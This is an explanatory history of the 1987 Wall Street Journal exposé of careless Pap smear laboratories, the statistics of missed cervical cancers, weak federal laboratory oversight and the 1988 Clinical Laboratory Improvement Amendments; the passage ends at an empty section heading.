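# The 1987 Pap smear laboratory exposé and the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988

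## How a Pap smear is read and how cancers are missed

The Pap smear is a test for cancer of the cervix, the neck of the womb, and for changes in cervical cells that can appear years before cancer. A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide, which a laboratory worker examines under a microscope. The test is named after George Papanicolaou, who described the method with the gynecologist Herbert Traut in 1941. It became widely used. *The Annual Pap Test* (Foltz and Kelsey, 1978) cites a 1973 survey in which nearly half of American women over 17 reported having a smear in the past year. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* and television reporters showed that some American laboratories read these slides cheaply, fast and badly, and that women had died after laboratories missed their cancers. Congress held hearings in 1988 and in October passed the Clinical Laboratory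 Improvement Amendments (CLIA 1988), which cover almost every medical laboratory in the country.

Poor reading of Pap smears is hard to detect from outside a laboratory, and nearly as hard from inside one, because of how the work is done. Leopold Koss, a pathologist at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, described that work in detail a few months after the law passed.

### From the clinic to the verdict

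A Pap smear needs cells from the outer surface of the cervix, the canal that leads into the womb, and the zone where the two linings meet. Koss (1989) describes how to collect them in *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*. The clinician opens the vagina with a speculum, without lubricant because it would contaminate the sample, and rotates an instrument firmly around the cervix with its tip in the canal. The clinician then spreads the cells from both sides of the instrument on a clean slide and must fix them before air dries and distorts them, either by leaving the slide in alcohol for fifteen minutes or by using a spray from about 25 centimetres away. Koss thought that a well-trained assistant usually did all this better than an untrained physician, who might find it boring. In his experience, 10% to 20% of routine smears were inadequate.

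At the laboratory, staff number the slide, wash off any spray, stain the cells and cover them with a thin piece of glass. They change or filter the stain daily so that cells floating in it do not settle on other women's slides. The slide should travel with a form giving the woman's age, medical history and earlier results.

The slide then goes to a cytotechnologist, a worker with one or two years of specialised schooling whose job is to look at every cell and mark anything abnormal in ink. A pathologist, who is a physician, reviews the suspicious slides and gives the diagnosis. If the cytotechnologist passes a slide as normal, the laboratory will usually report it as normal without a physician looking at it, so the safety of the test depends mostly on that first search.

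Many laboratories still reported results in five classes that Papanicolaou had devised, from normal through "atypical" and suspicious to cancer. Dysplasia, meaning abnormal growth, and carcinoma in situ, in which cancerous-looking cells have not yet broken out of the surface layer, fall between normal tissue and invasive cancer. Koss estimated that at most one in ten of these precancerous lesions would become invasive if untreated. Trained readers often disagree about how to classify a slide. Foltz and Kelsey describe a 1977 experiment in which ten readers, four of them students, examined 112 slides and disagreed significantly on 38% of the carcinomas in situ and 44% of the invasive cancers.

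An abnormal report should lead to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and a biopsy. Some doctors took a second smear instead. Koss considered this dangerous because a repeat smear within days or weeks can come back completely negative in about 60% of patients with significant lesions. The doctor then dismisses the first result as a laboratory mistake and reassures the patient. Some of these women later die of cervical cancer, and Koss complained that people then blamed their deaths on poor laboratory work.

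### How long a slide takes

A smear holds between 50,000 and 300,000 cells. Koss put the minimum time for a careful search at five minutes, a pace of roughly 170 to 1,000 cells a second. He calculated that at five minutes a slide, one person could read at most 12 slides an hour, 90 in a 7.5-hour day, 450 in a week and 21,600 in a 48-week year.

That figure is a ceiling for someone who never tires. Koss doubted that more than a few people could read 90 slides a day adequately. After an hour at the microscope a reader needs a ten-minute break, and reading the clinical notes and logging each result take time as well. Many women also have two slides. Allowing for all this he arrived at 50 cases a day, 250 a week and 12,000 a year, the limit that the American Society of Cytology, the field's professional body, had proposed. (The sum is looser than it looks, since Koss moves between cases and smears.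 Fifty women with two slides each would make 100 slides, more than his own daily ceiling.)

Koss wrote that the evidence for the limit of 12,000 "admittedly is anecdotal and not based on a controlled study". Nobody had properly measured whether readers miss more when they hurry or when they work late in the day.

Koss knew of one trial of screening speed, published only as a meeting abstract. Andrew Ricci, a cytotechnologist whom Koss called superbly talented, screened 4,184 cases, each with a cervical and a vaginal smear, spending no more than two minutes on each slide. At that pace a reader would finish 225 slides in a working day. Ricci only had to sort the cases into inadequate, normal or needing attention, not diagnose them. Of the 4,046 adequate cases, he called 3,484 normal and set 562 aside. A second reading of all the slides at the ordinary pace found 17 precancerous lesions of the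 cervix among the 562. Among the cases he had called normal, it found three significant abnormalities of the cervix and two cancers of the lining of the womb.

Koss concluded that two minutes was hardly enough even for an experienced reader, but the trial gives only weak support for that conclusion. Ricci missed three of only 20 lesions, a rate of 15%, and did not read similar slides at five minutes each for comparison. Careful laboratories working at normal speed have reported miss rates as high or higher. But the trial tested one exceptional reader on an easier task than the real one, so it does not show that an average reader could work safely at the same pace. The case for a workload limit in 1989 rested on professional judgment and on the plain implausibility of searching a few hundred thousand cells in a minute or two.

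### Sampling error, laboratory error and the false-negative rate

A false negative is a smear that the laboratory reports as normal when the woman has cancer or a precancerous lesion. In its 1997 recommendations, *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention distinguished two causes. In a sampling error, the abnormal cells never reach the slide, because the lesion is small or out of reach or because the cells stay on the instrument. In a laboratory error, the cells are on the slide but someone overlooks or misjudges them. There may be only a handful, blood and inflammation may hide them, or the reader may not be paying attention.

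Laboratories cannot correct sampling errors or detect most of them, because a slide that missed the lesion can look the same as one from a healthy woman. Such errors are common. Foltz and Kelsey cite a 1974 study in which doctors took two samples from each woman at the same visit. When one sample showed carcinoma in situ, the other lacked the abnormal cells at least a third of the time. For milder lesions, it lacked them at least half the time.

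Sources disagree on how to divide the blame for false negatives. In NIH's *Cervical Cancer* (1996), an expert panel of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, split it evenly. In USPSTF's *Cervical Cancer* (1996), the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that grades the evidence for preventive care, cited a study that attributed 64% of them to poor sampling.

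The false-negative rate is the number of missed cases divided by all the cases there were, missed and found together:

false-negative rate = missed ÷ (missed + found)

In an example from CDC, a laboratory reads 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal. A second reading of the other 980 finds five more. The laboratory missed five of the 25 abnormal slides, so its false-negative rate is 20%. Dividing the five misses by the 980 normal reports would give about 0.5% and make the laboratory look far more accurate than it was.

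Published work has confused the two calculations for years. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* reviews past studies whose reported rates range from under 1% to 93%, partly because some authors used the wrong denominator and partly because others examined only the old slides of women who later turned out to have serious disease. The two figures can differ widely. In a 1987 study included in the review, researchers reread 19,474 smears that two university medical centers had called negative and found that 2.0% of those reports were wrong, while the false-negative rate was 30%.

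A high accuracy figure hides missed cases in the same way. Foltz and Kelsey pointed this out nine years before the scandal, when the test's promoters were quoting accuracy of 95% or more. If five of 1,000 women have the disease, a test that misses one of them and wrongly flags 50 healthy women classifies 949 correctly, or about 95%. With the same number of false alarms, a test that missed all five would still classify 945 correctly, or 94.5%.

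The true false-negative rate for an ordinary smear remains uncertain, because measuring it properly would require biopsies on large numbers of women with normal results. NIH estimated that a single smear misses about 20% of cases, counting both kinds of error. USPSTF found that the figures most often quoted in the literature were 20% to 45%. Duke University's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (1999), a review of the evidence, concluded from the least biased studies that a single smear catches only about half of cases. For the laboratory's share alone, CDC thought that human readers could not get below about 5%, and that a rate above 20% might indicate a problem. One missed cancer therefore proves little about the laboratory that missed it. Distinguishing a bad laboratory from an unlucky one requires knowing its error rate, which means rereading a large number of slides.

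### Why rescreening a tenth of the slides is a weak check

As a safeguard, federal rules required a second reading of 10% of the slides that a laboratory had reported as normal. Koss called this a very poor measure, partly because each laboratory chose the slides as it liked. The check is weak even when the slides are chosen at random.

Suppose a screener reads 12,000 smears in a year, 600 of them abnormal, and misses 20% of the abnormal ones. About 11,500 smears will be reported as normal, including the 120 missed ones. A random tenth of those smears will include about 12 of the missed ones. For a colleague with the same workload who misses only 10%, a random tenth will include about six.

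| | Screener who misses 20% | Screener who misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal smears in the year | 600 | 600 |
| Missed cases | 120 | 60 |
| Missed cases in a random 10% sample | about 12 | about 6 |
| Of these, found by a second reader who catches 30% | about 4 | about 2 |

The yearly figures of twelve and six missed cases are averages, and counts this small vary by chance. In a little under one year in ten, the worse screener's sample would contain no more missed cases than the better one's. A supervisor who checked monthly would be comparing an average of one missed case with an average of a half, and in about a third of months the worse screener's sample would contain none.

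The calculation so far assumes that the second reader finds every missed case in the sample, which the evidence contradicts. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a clinical trial in which rescreening caught only 30% of the missed slides when even the mildest abnormality counted, and none when the threshold was higher. The second reader is searching more than a thousand slides for about a dozen that a colleague has already missed. At 30%, rescreening would find about four missed cases a year for the worse screener and two for the better one, and the worse screener would look no worse in more than a quarter of years. The same weakness makes laboratories overestimate their own performance. Most that measured it by rescreening reported catching well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies found that laboratories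 caught around 80%.

The check is even less effective at protecting patients. Of the 120 women with missed disease, 108 are outside the sample, so the check cannot correct their false reports.

Readers can differ widely in the share of abnormal slides they catch. Renshaw and colleagues used another method at a Montreal hospital, where one cytotechnologist looked quickly at each slide before a different one read it in full. Because the quick reader also saw the slides that the full reading would find abnormal, the laboratory could measure how often the quick look missed them and correct for those misses. Over 16 months and 51,792 smears, the laboratory caught 85% to 88% of abnormal slides, but individuals ranged from 64% to 100%. Some had read only a few hundred slides, so part of that spread is due to chance.

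Koss reviewed the other checks available in the 1980s. A supervisor could slip known abnormal slides into the pile, but this required false records, and experienced readers learned to spot the planted slides. Comparing smears with biopsies was inherently flawed because an abnormal smear had usually led to the biopsy. He preferred to recheck a woman's older slides whenever a new one was abnormal. This required computer records and at least five years of stored slides, which was a particular burden for the largest laboratories. British laboratories later used a different method. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, experts there recommended a 60-second recheck of every negative slide over a full second reading of 10%.

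### Repeat smears, and the women who had none

A test that misses a fifth or even half of cases can still save many lives if women have it often enough. Precancerous lesions usually take years to become invasive, so a lesion that one smear misses will generally still be treatable at the next. In a CDC example, a laboratory misses 25% of cases. If three yearly smears are independent, the chance that all three miss a lesion is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%.

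If each smear has a 50% chance of missing a lesion, three smears in a row will all miss it in 12.5% of women who have one, or one in eight. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. The instrument may miss a lesion high in the cervical canal every year, and a clinic that sends its slides to a careless laboratory one year may well do so the next.

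The US Preventive Services Task Force cites a study of eight screening programmes in Europe and Canada, covering more than 1.8 million women. The study estimated that a smear every ten years reduces invasive cervical cancer by 64%, every five years by 84%, every three years by 91% and every year by 93.5%. Most of the benefit comes from being screened even once a decade, and yearly smears still fail to prevent some cancers.

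According to the CDC, the US death rate from invasive cervical cancer fell by 70% after the Pap smear was introduced. Foltz and Kelsey give 7,108 deaths in 1968 and 5,525 in 1976, and the estimate for 1997 was 4,900. It is less certain how much of the decline is due to the smear, because nobody ever ran a randomised trial. By the 1970s, surgeons had also removed the womb from nearly a fifth of American women in their forties, most of whom could no longer get the disease. Still, cervical cancer deaths fell by 20% to 60% in several countries after they started screening programmes, and the USPSTF gave regular smears its highest grade.

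Most of the women who still died had not had regular smears, so even perfect laboratory work would not have helped them. CDC expected the majority of the 1997 deaths to be among women who had never had a smear or had gone five years without one. NIH reported that half of women with newly diagnosed invasive cancer had never had a smear and that another 10% had not had one in five years. The proportion has barely changed since. *A population study of screening history and diagnostic outcomes* (Benard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the medical records of 376 women diagnosed from 2013 to 2016 and found that 60% had not had a screening test in the preceding five years.

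Some women develop cervical cancer despite having had Pap smears. CDC's *Cervical Cancer Control* reports the results of a Rhode Island health department review of hospital records from 1980 to 1986. Among patients aged 20 to 39 whose screening history was on file, 22 women, or 67%, had a negative smear within three years of their diagnosis. Another six had an abnormal result followed by a delay in treatment. The numbers are small, and the records do not show whether the negative results came from misread slides, bad samples or unusually fast-growing cancers.

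Stuart, McGregor and colleagues (1997), in *Review of the screening history of Alberta women with invasive cervical cancer*, traced 246 women diagnosed in 1990 and 1991. Pathologists reread the women's old slides, mixed with normal slides from other women to guard against hindsight bias. About 45% of the women had never had a smear or had gone at least three years without one. The laboratory had wrongly called a slide normal for 42 women. They made up only 17% of the 246, but about half of the 85 women for whom the team could confirm a smear in the previous three years and classify what had gone wrong.

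## Before 1987: cheap screening and weak federal rules

By the 1980s the United States had two sets of federal rules to limit laboratory error, both from the 1960s. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and poor people, set conditions for many of the laboratories they paid. The Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967 (CLIA 1967) required laboratories to hold a federal licence to test specimens from other states. Neither set of rules limited how many slides a person could read in a day.

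### The 1967 Act and the Medicare conditions

CLIA 1967 followed an earlier alarm over laboratory error. In May 1967, the head of the agency now called CDC and Wilbur Cohen, a senior official in the federal health department, told a House committee that laboratories got as many as a quarter of their tests wrong. *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* (Mahkorn 1995) recounts how pathologists attacked the figure. William Sunderman, a pioneer of proficiency testing (sending laboratories samples whose correct answers the tester knows), disputed it, and officials defended it mainly with his own work from 1945. Twenty-two pathologists sent Congress rebuttals. The bill still passed, with help from Senator Jacob Javits and a front-page story in the *New York Times*.

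Mahkorn was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to argue for deregulating doctors' laboratories. Still, the quoted error rates do look unreliable. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Fraud and Abuse Among Clinical Laboratories* (1976) repeats a claim from hearings between 1965 and 1967 that laboratories performed up to 75% of procedures incorrectly, three times Cohen's figure.

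The Act covered few laboratories. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *Report of the Joint Subcommittee Studying Clinical Laboratory Testing* (1989), it applied to laboratories that accepted more than 100 specimens a year in interstate commerce, and it exempted those in doctors' offices and those that tested only for insurance policies. About 900 laboratories needed a licence in 1975. Senator Edward Kennedy described them as 6% of the nation's laboratories, which is roughly right for the 14,000 in hospitals and independent businesses. The share was nearer 1% with the 50,000 to 80,000 in doctors' offices included.

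The Medicare conditions applied more widely. By the late 1980s about 12,000 laboratories were subject to federal rules, some 4,500 of them independent of any hospital or doctor's practice. *Quality Assurance and Disciplinary Action for Independent Clinical Laboratories* (1989), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists seven conditions. A laboratory had to obey state and local law, have a qualified director and qualified supervisors, and employ enough trained people for the volume and variety of its work. It could perform only tests it was qualified to do, and had to take part in proficiency testing where an approved programme existed. It also had to have adequate records and premises, and satisfactory quality control.

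A doctor's own laboratory did not have to meet these conditions, even when Medicare paid for the test. A laboratory that operated within one state and did no Medicare work was subject only to state law. Virginia, for example, had no law covering private laboratories that read Pap smears.

The main federal safeguard for Pap smears was a rule that the laboratory's director or a qualified supervisor do a second reading of a random tenth of the normal slides. But Koss described a free choice of slides, which suggests that nobody enforced the random sampling. CDC had once required an examination in cytology, the study of cells, but dropped it.

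The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the part of HHS that ran Medicare, wrote and enforced the laboratory rules, with scientific advice from CDC. State agencies inspected the laboratories, judged their proficiency tests and recommended penalties, but HCFA made the final decision to expel a laboratory from Medicare.

### Inspections and penalties

In 1981 the Inspector General's office audited this system and reported that HHS had no effective way to remove a substandard laboratory from Medicare. Attempts to revoke a licence were long delayed or eventually reversed, and regulators had no agreed national standard for passing a proficiency test. The office reviewed the system again in time for the 1988 congressional hearings. It surveyed the certification agencies of all 50 states, interviewed about 50 experts and found many of the same faults.

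From 1985 to 1987, HCFA expelled 53 laboratories from Medicare completely, mainly for poor quality control, untrained staff or breaches of state licensing law, and barred another 25 from Medicare in one or more specialties. Even if all 78 were independent laboratories, they made up less than 2% of independent laboratories over the three years.

The low number of terminations may not have meant that regulation was lax. HCFA staff told the auditors that a laboratory with a problem would usually fix it, stop offering the test or send the test to another laboratory before termination became necessary. Illinois had sent 30 to 40 warning letters in three years without recommending any terminations. Four-fifths of the state officials thought the process identified problem laboratories.

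But a laboratory could also satisfy inspectors by submitting a plan to correct the deficiencies a state had found. Once the state accepted the plan, the findings effectively lapsed until the next inspection, which might be one or two years away. About a quarter of the states complained that HCFA took too long to act, and one inspector said that "many of our cases just die on the vine."

Inspections had also become rarer. Budget cuts had reduced the number of inspectors, and HCFA wanted them to concentrate on nursing homes, which it considered more dangerous to patients. It therefore required states to visit only 68% of laboratories each year. Idaho had one inspector for every six Medicare laboratories, while seven states had one for 60 or more. HCFA did not send inspectors more often to laboratories with bad records.

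Expulsion was almost the only federal penalty. HCFA had never fined a laboratory for deficiencies, and Congress did not tell it to write rules for milder penalties until 1987. Expulsion did not always take effect, since three of the 37 laboratories that HCFA terminated fully or partly in 1987 kept receiving payments as before.

Proficiency tests could in principle reveal problems that an occasional visit would miss. A testing organisation mailed samples to each laboratory, usually every quarter, and a laboratory that failed in three consecutive quarters, or in three out of four, risked losing approval for that kind of test. But each state set its own pass mark, which for the same specialty was 70% in some states and 80% in others.

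Almost 90% of state inspectors also believed that laboratories gave the test samples special treatment. A laboratory might hand the sample to its best analyst, test it several times or send it to another laboratory for a second opinion. Only 27 states had evidence of this, and HCFA had expelled no laboratories for it in three years. In one case, billing records showed that a laboratory had sent its sample out, but the records were missing when inspectors returned to confirm this. The College of American Pathologists, which ran one of the main testing programmes, agreed that laboratories handled the samples differently but maintained that this did not make a failing laboratory pass.

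Few readers of Pap smears had to take a proficiency test. The College ran a voluntary programme that included smears, and according to Koss it showed that some pathologists did not recognise clearly abnormal ones. The report on those results attracted little attention.

### New York's examination and California's limit

About half the states licensed laboratories, but only a tenth gave Pap smears any special oversight. New York had the most demanding rules. State officials hand-delivered a set of ten slides to each laboratory and individually tested every cytotechnologist and the supervising pathologist. Koss, who worked in New York, wrote that the state suspended the director's licence after a pathologist failed twice, but the Inspector General's office described four chances to pass. Koss knew of no other state with a compulsory examination, and thought that New York's had improved its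 pathologists a good deal.

From 1978 to 1984, only ten of about 1,000 laboratories in the New York programme failed three tests, and only one of those failed a fourth. This could mean that the examination had raised standards, or that it was easy to pass. Ten slides are too few to detect a moderately careless reader. If five of them are abnormal, a reader who misses 20% of abnormal slides will still catch all five about a third of the time, and at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time. Readers also knew they were being watched, so the examination measured their skill but not how well they read late in a long day.

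California law barred laboratories from requiring a cytotechnologist to read more than 75 slides a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* explained in May 1988 that the limit did not work because cytotechnologists could still volunteer to read more, and laboratories that paid by the slide gave them a reason to do so. Donald York, the president of the state's association of cytotechnologists, said that they found the extra money hard to refuse.

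The limit also applied to each job separately. York estimated that about 150 cytotechnologists in the Los Angeles area worked two jobs and that they averaged 150 to 250 slides a day, but he did not say how he arrived at these figures. Over twelve hours without a break, 150 slides would allow just under five minutes each, and 250 a little under three. Specialists interviewed by the Inspector General's office, who were also giving impressions rather than counts, said that excessive workloads ran as high as 200 to 300 slides a day, compared with the 80 that professional organisations recommended.

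Enforcement in California was no stricter than elsewhere. The state inspected its 920 Medicare laboratories every two years and the other 1,080 licensed laboratories every one to five years. It did not inspect doctors' offices.

### Cheap smears and pay by the slide

Doctors and clinics, not the women who needed accurate results, chose the laboratories, and they had reasons to choose cheap ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported in 1990 that some laboratories had charged doctors as little as $1 for a smear to win their orders for more expensive tests. A smear typically cost $20 to $50. "In the past, the cheapest was the best," said Dorothy Rosenthal, the chief of cytology at the UCLA Medical Center. In California and some other states, doctors could also add their own mark-up to a laboratory's price, so they could keep more when the laboratory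 charged less.

A price of $1 a smear could not pay for careful reading. A reader working at Koss's absolute ceiling of 21,600 smears a year would bring in $21,600, barely more than the $20,000 or so that a qualified cytotechnologist earned in Los Angeles in 1988. At the recommended 12,000 a year, the figure would be $12,000. The laboratory also had to pay for stains, glass, couriers, supervisors and a pathologist. It could cover the loss with profits from other tests or have people read faster.

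Public clinics also chose laboratories on price. Virginia's health department sent all its public clinics' smears to a laboratory in Texas, under a law that gave contracts to the lowest bidder. The state's health commissioner said that price counted only among bidders who met the department's requirements. Several experts told a state legislative subcommittee that they doubted the quality of the work, and the subcommittee recommended exempting such contracts from competitive bidding. The commissioner warned that this would cost more.

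The press called the cheapest high-volume laboratories "Pap mills". Many of them paid by the slide, known as piecework, and some let readers take slides home, where nobody supervised them. Piecework meant that a laboratory's wage costs rose and fell with its orders, and that every extra minute a reader spent on a difficult slide reduced their hourly wage. Full-time starting salaries in California ranged from about $14,000 to $26,000, so an evening of piecework was attractive. York thought that readers in that position could even convince themselves that they were "doing a good job".

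Cancer Screening Services in North Hollywood processed 855,000 smears in 1987. At 12,000 smears a year each, that would take about 71 full-time readers. The laboratory's president, Virginia Cardin, said that full-time staff usually read 80 to 100 slides a day, a pace that would require 36 to 45 readers working 240 days a year. The laboratory also used part-time readers paid by the slide. In the spring of 1988, 15 to 20 of them went on strike and won increases of 80 cents to $1 a slide.

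Cardin presented the laboratory as more careful than its rivals because a supervisor rechecked 10% of each reader's normal slides every day. Cardin said these checks showed that 5% to 6% of the slides first read as normal had been misread. In its 1997 recommendations, CDC wrote that a second reading generally finds precancerous lesions or cancer in fewer than 1% of normal slides. If the laboratory had reported 5% of its smears as abnormal and was wrong about 5% of the rest, it would have missed nearly as many abnormal smears as it found, a false-negative rate of almost 50%. Cardin may have been counting trivial changes that CDC would have ignored, in which case the true rate was much lower.

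Meanwhile, the supply of slide readers was shrinking. About 20% of cytotechnologist positions in California were vacant, and the state had three training programmes left, with nine students in total. Virginia had lost three programmes, and a new one at Old Dominion University had attracted no applicants. Koss blamed the end of federal support for the schools, which then had to charge substantial tuition. The Virginia legislators added that professional bodies had begun to require a degree for certification, and that women, who made up most of the profession, could now find better-paid careers.

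Wages in California had been slow to rise despite the shortage. Piecework probably contributed to the delay, because a laboratory that could not fill a post could pay someone who already had a job elsewhere to read the slides. It also meant that any strict limit on slides per reader would be expensive. Koss expected an immediate, acute shortage of readers if high-volume laboratories cut the load to 50 smears a day.

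### Earlier warnings and why no law followed

Congress had heard about misread Pap smears twelve years before the scandal. At Senate hearings in September 1975, Senator Javits entered a 1971 Los Angeles lawsuit into the record. A laboratory had reported a wrong result from an inadequate smear, which delayed the diagnosis, and the patient developed invasive cancer. CDC estimated that laboratories got 15% of all tests wrong, and another study put the figure at 26% for laboratories approved by Medicare and Medicaid. Senator Kennedy wrote afterwards that reports of "bureaucratic infighting" in the health department were as troubling as the reports of shoddy work.

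The same month, the Special Committee on Aging began looking into laboratory fraud. Its staff worked with the Better Government Association, a Chicago civic group, to investigate 21 laboratories that handled most of the Medicaid testing in Illinois. Kickbacks to doctors and clinic owners, commonly disguised as rent for a small space in the clinic, averaged 30% of the laboratories' public-aid business in the state. The committee judged that at least $45 million of the $213 million a year that Medicare and Medicaid paid for laboratory tests was fraudulent or unnecessary. Its June 1976 report devoted only four pages to the quality of the work, but it described a market in which laboratories won doctors' business by paying kickbacks, and accuracy attracted few customers.

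In April 1976 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen laboratory standards, apply them uniformly across the country, and add penalties for kickbacks and false billing. The House held hearings on a companion bill. Neither bill became law, and Congress did not revise the 1967 Act until 1988. Congress did create an inspector general for health programmes in 1976 to address fraud, as the committee had recommended. Five years later that office audited laboratory regulation and found it ineffective.

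The armed forces also had problems. *Diagnostic performance of United States Air Force cytology laboratories* (Luff and Lobritz, 1989) describes how the Air Force reviewed old cases and then concentrated its smear reading in ten centres, which handled about 375,000 cases a year. At first, two centres reported 1% of smears as abnormal and two others nearly 6%, although their patients were similar. Biopsies supported the higher rates, so the centres at 1% had probably been missing most abnormal smears. After seven years of training, visits and shared statistics, the rates ranged from 3.5% to 7%. The Air Force could compare centres by counting their results, without rereading any slides, but none of the seven Medicare conditions required civilian laboratories to report such a count.

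These warnings probably did not lead to a law partly because the victims were hard to identify. If a laboratory missed a woman's cancer, she might learn of it years later from a different doctor and never find out who had read her slide. Javits made this point in 1975, saying that the patient "just gets a result". The Virginia legislators found that the public assumed laboratories were already regulated. The smear also had an excellent reputation, and deaths from cervical cancer were falling.

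The error statistics did not make up for the lack of identified victims. They were averages across every kind of test, from blood sugar to tuberculosis, and critics could challenge them. In 1980 Joseph Boutwell, a senior CDC official, put the error rate in some common tests at 14%, but according to Mahkorn he later admitted that this estimate was much too high. Specialists had published concerns about Pap smears in particular, but Koss observed that women's rights advocates had paid little attention to the issue.

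The people who knew most about Pap smear screening often stood to lose from tighter rules. Piecework topped up slide readers' low salaries, laboratories depended on volume, and doctors profited from the mark-up on tests. These groups still had influence in California in the spring of 1988, after months of national publicity. State legislators proposed limiting each reader to 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year. Under pressure from the industry, a state Senate committee removed the daily limit from a separate bill. The California Medical Association had given more than $1 million to political campaigns in three years. Its spokesman said that supporters of the legislation had not shown "major evidence" of a problem in the state.

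HHS could have fixed some of the faults without a new law. In a 1981 audit, the Inspector General had told it that it needed national standards for proficiency tests. CDC proposed a uniform pass mark of 80% in December 1987, six years after the audit and a month after the *Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page story on Pap smears. The newspaper may not have prompted the proposal, because the Inspector General's office noted that the department had long been working on laboratory standards.

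## 1987: what the Wall Street Journal and television reported

In 1987, Walt Bogdanich's articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, and the television reports that followed the main one, made misread Pap smears a national story. Bogdanich, an investigative reporter who had joined the paper in 1984, began with a death. Earlier critics of American laboratories had relied mostly on error percentages, which the laboratories' defenders could dispute.

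### The articles and the broadcasts

Bogdanich's first article, "Medical Labs, Trusted as Largely Error-Free, Are Far from Infallible", appeared in February 1987. It opened with Janice Johnson, a mother of two who had died of cancer at 34, "never knowing why her disease had been so unforgiving". Mahkorn, who quotes this opening and thought the press coverage naive and sometimes sensational, says Bogdanich then described several other people harmed by laboratory errors and attacked the lack of government regulation. Bogdanich concentrated on Pap smears and on cholesterol tests in shopping malls.

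Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), an association of journalists, has an undated catalogue entry for what may be the same article. According to the entry, incompetence in "laboratory sweatshops" leads to errors in cholesterol tests and Pap smears, and about one in four cancers goes undetected.

The main article on Pap smears ran on the front page on 2 November, after a year-long investigation. Virginia's legislators knew it as "Lax Laboratories". Three documents from the next year and a half record some of what Bogdanich reported:

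- The HHS Office of Inspector General quotes the claim that Pap tests failed to reveal cancer or abnormal cells 20% to 40% of the time. This made the smear "one of the most inaccurate of all clinical laboratory procedures".
- A resolution of the Virginia legislature, reprinted in the Virginia Board of Health Professions' *Review of Need to Regulate Cytotechnologists and Cytotechnicians in Virginia* (1989), credits the *Journal* with showing that reading smears cheaply and in bulk was a lucrative business with almost no regulation.
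- Koss cites the newspaper for two facts about workloads. Laboratories often ignored the recommended limit of 12,000 smears a year, and readers in California got round the state's daily limit by taking second jobs.

The Virginia resolution also lists untrained readers, fatigue, assembly-line work and an error rate of at least 10%, without specifying which of these points came from the *Journal*.

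The Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in Congress, reprinted four articles on the subject on 10 November, eight days after the front-page story. The index, *Health* (1987), lists the February article and "Pap Test Misses Much Cervical Cancer Through Labs' Errors", which is evidently the November story. The third title is "In Oklahoma, a Different Lab To Screen Pap Tests Means Very Different Results", and the fourth advises women to ask who will screen their test.

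Television took up the subject the same week. From 9 to 11 November, WGN-TV in Chicago broadcast reports on misdiagnoses that it traced to slipshod laboratory practices, according to IRE, whose one-sentence summary names no laboratory. According to the Inspector General's office, a documentary shown in the Washington area in December claimed that laboratories used untrained staff, that patients died because of wrong results, and that cytotechnologists often had to read two to three times the recommended number of cases a day. The documentary was probably part of the series on medical laboratories that the Virginia General Assembly attributes to Channel 4 News in Washington.

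The *Journal* returned to the Pap smear on page 17 on 29 December, and *Newsweek* covered it on 25 January 1988. Later that year Bogdanich won the Pulitzer Prize for Specialized Reporting. The citation, for a "chilling series of reports on faulty testing by American medical laboratories", covers more than Pap smears. Bogdanich wrote more about the subject in a 1991 book, *The Great White Lie*, according to Investigating Power, a website about investigative journalists.

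### Did the test miss 20% to 40% of cases?

Bogdanich's figure makes sense only as a false-negative rate, and as such it agreed with much of the research available at the time. Koss cites a study in which smears missed about half of invasive cancers, and screening errors caused at least 28% of precancerous lesions to be missed. He also cites reports that taking two smears at once reduced false negatives for precancerous lesions by at least 20%.

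Doctors' representatives gave lower figures than Bogdanich, whose range started at 20%. John Whitelaw, who spoke on legislation for the American College of Obstetrics and Gynecology, told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that the usual error rate was 5% to 20%, depending on the skill of the person who took the sample and the person who read it. Later reviews by the NIH, the US Preventive Services Task Force and Duke University mostly supported Bogdanich, with figures from about 20% to about half.

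The headline blamed the misses on "Labs' Errors", which the figure alone did not show. In many of these cases, the abnormal cells had never reached the slide. If half of all misses were sampling errors, as the NIH panel thought, laboratories overlooked or misjudged 10% to 20% of cases. If sampling accounted for 64% of misses, as in the study that the Task Force cited, the laboratories' share was 7% to 14%.

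A 1987 rereading of negative smears from two university medical centers found a false-negative rate of 30%, which suggests a higher share. All of those misses were laboratory errors, because rereading can only find cells that are on the slide. The laboratories' share could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. The upper half of Bogdanich's range, from 30% to 40%, is too high to be laboratory error alone.

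The university result also makes the 20% to 40% figure weaker evidence of a scandal, because it shows that respected institutions could have miss rates that high. Showing that Pap mills did worse would have required comparing their miss rates with those of careful laboratories reading slides from similar women. The Oklahoma article, judging by its title, made roughly this kind of comparison, and the Air Force had compared its own centres. The national figure did not come from either kind of comparison.

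The claim that the smear was among the most inaccurate laboratory tests depends on how one counts errors. If 50 of every 1,000 smears are abnormal and the laboratory misses 20% to 40% of them, it issues 10 to 20 false normal reports, which are 1% to 2% of all its reports. Officials had told Congress in 1975 that laboratories got 15% of all tests wrong. Measured as a share of all reports, the smear's error rate looks unusually low, even though the test misses a large share of the women it is supposed to find.

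Other error figures circulated with no indication of what they were a percentage of. Virginia's legislators were told of an error rate of "at least ten percent" and of incorrect readings of 10% or more. Missing disease in 10% of the women who had it would be a good result, but misreading 10% of all smears would mean 100 wrong reports in every 1,000, which is more than the number of abnormal smears that most laboratories saw.

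### What one laboratory's rechecks implied

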